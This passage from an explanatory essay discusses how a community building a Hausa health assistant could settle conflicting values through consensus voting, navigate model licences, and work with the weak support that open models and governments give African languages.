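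But a community contains people with conflicting interests, such as the mother and the grandmother. If male heads of household or senior women provide most of the labels, the assistant may learn to tell young mothers to obey, even though those mothers may have had no part in the decision. Cheap annotation also makes it easier for a government to do the same on a larger scale, by writing the charter itself and then describing the result as national culture.

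A version of this problem appears in Wightman and colleagues' results. The researchers suggest that part of the gap between the models and more religious respondents comes from questions about gender equality and same-sex couples, on which most models either refused to answer or supported equal rights. Training a model to match those respondents better would partly make it less supportive of equal rights. This would leave some members of the same religious groups worse off, so a higher alignment score is not always an improvement.

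Pluralistic alignment, which tries to build models that serve people with different values, is a partial answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, by Sorensen and colleagues (2024), describes models that present the range of reasonable answers, models that adopt a perspective the user asks for, and models whose answers match the spread of opinion in a population. Offering the Hausa mother both ways of handling the conversation would combine the first two approaches. It would protect her from a majority she disagrees with, but only if that majority lets the assistant offer the choice.

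Voting rules can also protect minorities. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organization, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They used Polis, an online platform that sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote. Polis can rank a statement by multiplying the share of each group that supports it:

$$\text{consensus}(s) = \prod_g p_g(s)$$

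A statement that one group strongly opposes gets a low score, however large the other groups are. Suppose the Hausa group's members fall into two opinion groups, with 80% of members in the first and 20% in the second:

| Statement | Support in larger group | Support in smaller group | Overall support | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell mothers to follow their elders' wishes | 95% | 20% | 80% | 0.19 |
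| Help mothers explain medical advice respectfully | 78% | 75% | 77% | 0.59 |

The first statement would win a simple vote, but the second has a clearly higher consensus score. But the method does not protect a minority that is too small or scattered to form its own opinion group, and it tends to select principles that nobody strongly dislikes. In the American exercise, a statement that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare divided the groups and did not make the final list. The exercise therefore did not resolve the kind of conflict that separates answers A and B, and a judge model would again have to settle it.

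The group could also exempt some things from any vote, such as accurate medical advice and the mother's right to a private conversation. Someone must still decide what to exempt. Nigerian law and medical ethics would be better starting points than a model's default behaviour, because people can challenge them in public.

If an annotator needs only 500 labels, a young women's association that dislikes the official assistant could train its own. Dissenters lack that alternative when only one organization can afford to build a model. Women without a phone, an organization or the freedom to choose their own assistant would still gain little.

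### Licences and control over outputs

A community that settles all of this still depends on whoever supplies its models. Apertus 1.5 has an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits modification and commercial use, but users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading it. Alibaba released its open Qwen3 models under the same licence. Terms can differ within a model family. Alibaba's earlier Qwen2.5 7B is also under Apache 2.0, but Qwen2.5 3B has a research licence that excludes commercial use.

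Meta and Google have attached more conditions. The licence for Llama 3.1 allows developers to train other models on its outputs, but if they distribute the result, its name must begin with "Llama". Google's terms for Gemma 3 count a model as a derivative if it is trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma, so Google's restrictions on use also apply to it. A Hausa assistant trained this way could therefore fall under Google's terms even if it contained none of Google's parameters.

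OpenAI's terms of use have long prohibited customers from using the outputs of its closed models to develop competing models. It is unclear whether a free health assistant in Hausa competes with ChatGPT, and a small charity could hardly afford a lawsuit to settle the question. The group can avoid it by having people and permissively licensed models produce its labels and candidate answers.

A licence doesn't give a community information that the supplier withholds. A comparison on the CSCS slides covers Apertus and the Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral, Llama and GPT models, and only Apertus has open training data. The slides promote Apertus, but the difference is real. If the Hausa group finds an odd preference in a Qwen-based annotator, it can't search the pretraining data for the cause.

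### National projects and Chinese base models

Few regional projects train their own base models. Dicta-LM, the Hebrew project, started from models by Mistral, NVIDIA and Alibaba. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, trained its first SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages from scratch, then built later ones on Llama and Gemma, and in 2025 released a version built on Qwen. It used other companies' models even though Singapore had announced S$70 million in 2023 for the national language-model programme that includes SEA-LION.

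Apertus was developed independently from the start, and training its first version took up to 4,096 graphics processors and 15 trillion tokens of text. This gives its developers control over the pretraining data, and institutions can run the model on their own computers. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents without a commercial provider, according to CSCS (2026). *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads, but also weaknesses on important tasks that limit the model's competitiveness. The project still used Qwen for its judges.

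The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, so a community that picks the best free model is more likely to inherit Alibaba's choices than Meta's or Google's. Many of Alibaba's Qwen models have an Apache licence, which gives the community more freedom to modify and share what it builds than Llama's terms would. Political subjects need separate tests, since Buyl and colleagues found that Chinese and Western models rate political figures differently. But a developer's country is a poor guide to the values that matter in the grandmother example, as the comparison of reward models built on Qwen, Gemma and Llama showed.

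A supplier can't take back a model that the group has already downloaded, but it can stop releasing new ones or change their terms. The group would still have its labels, prompts and charter. If it keeps them in a form that works with any model, it can retrain its annotator on another company's base model in an afternoon.

### Capacity in African languages

Hausa is better placed than most African languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) lists it among 15 languages that are "fully ready" for inclusion in AI safety tests. The report bases its categories on the amount of text online, translation quality, the number of speakers and whether a country where the language is spoken has a national AI policy. The label is relative, since all African languages together make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large multilingual collection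 of non-English web text.

The models that a community can run itself also have the most trouble with these languages. Azime and colleagues compared average scores on seven tasks in English and in 14 African languages, including Hausa:

| Model | English | African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 | 39.6 | 30.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 |
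| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better. But the Hausa group faces a hard choice between closed models, which understood African languages far better, and open ones, which gave users more control.

Government support is limited. Azime and colleagues cite a count in which only 12 of Africa's 54 countries had a national AI policy, including Nigeria. Most of the native speakers and local technologists they surveyed did not know of any national strategy or investment, and respondents generally saw government support as minimal or unclear. Azime and colleagues call for government grants and for communities to take charge of collecting text that reflects their own values and social norms.

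Until governments provide that money, much of it will come from outside. MLCommons, an industry consortium, funded the readiness report itself with a grant through the Masakhane Research Foundation, which supports language research by and for Africans. A grant agreement can decide who owns the labels, who writes the instructions and who may change them later, so outside funding can bring outside control, though it doesn't have to. The Hausa group should settle those terms before it collects any labels.
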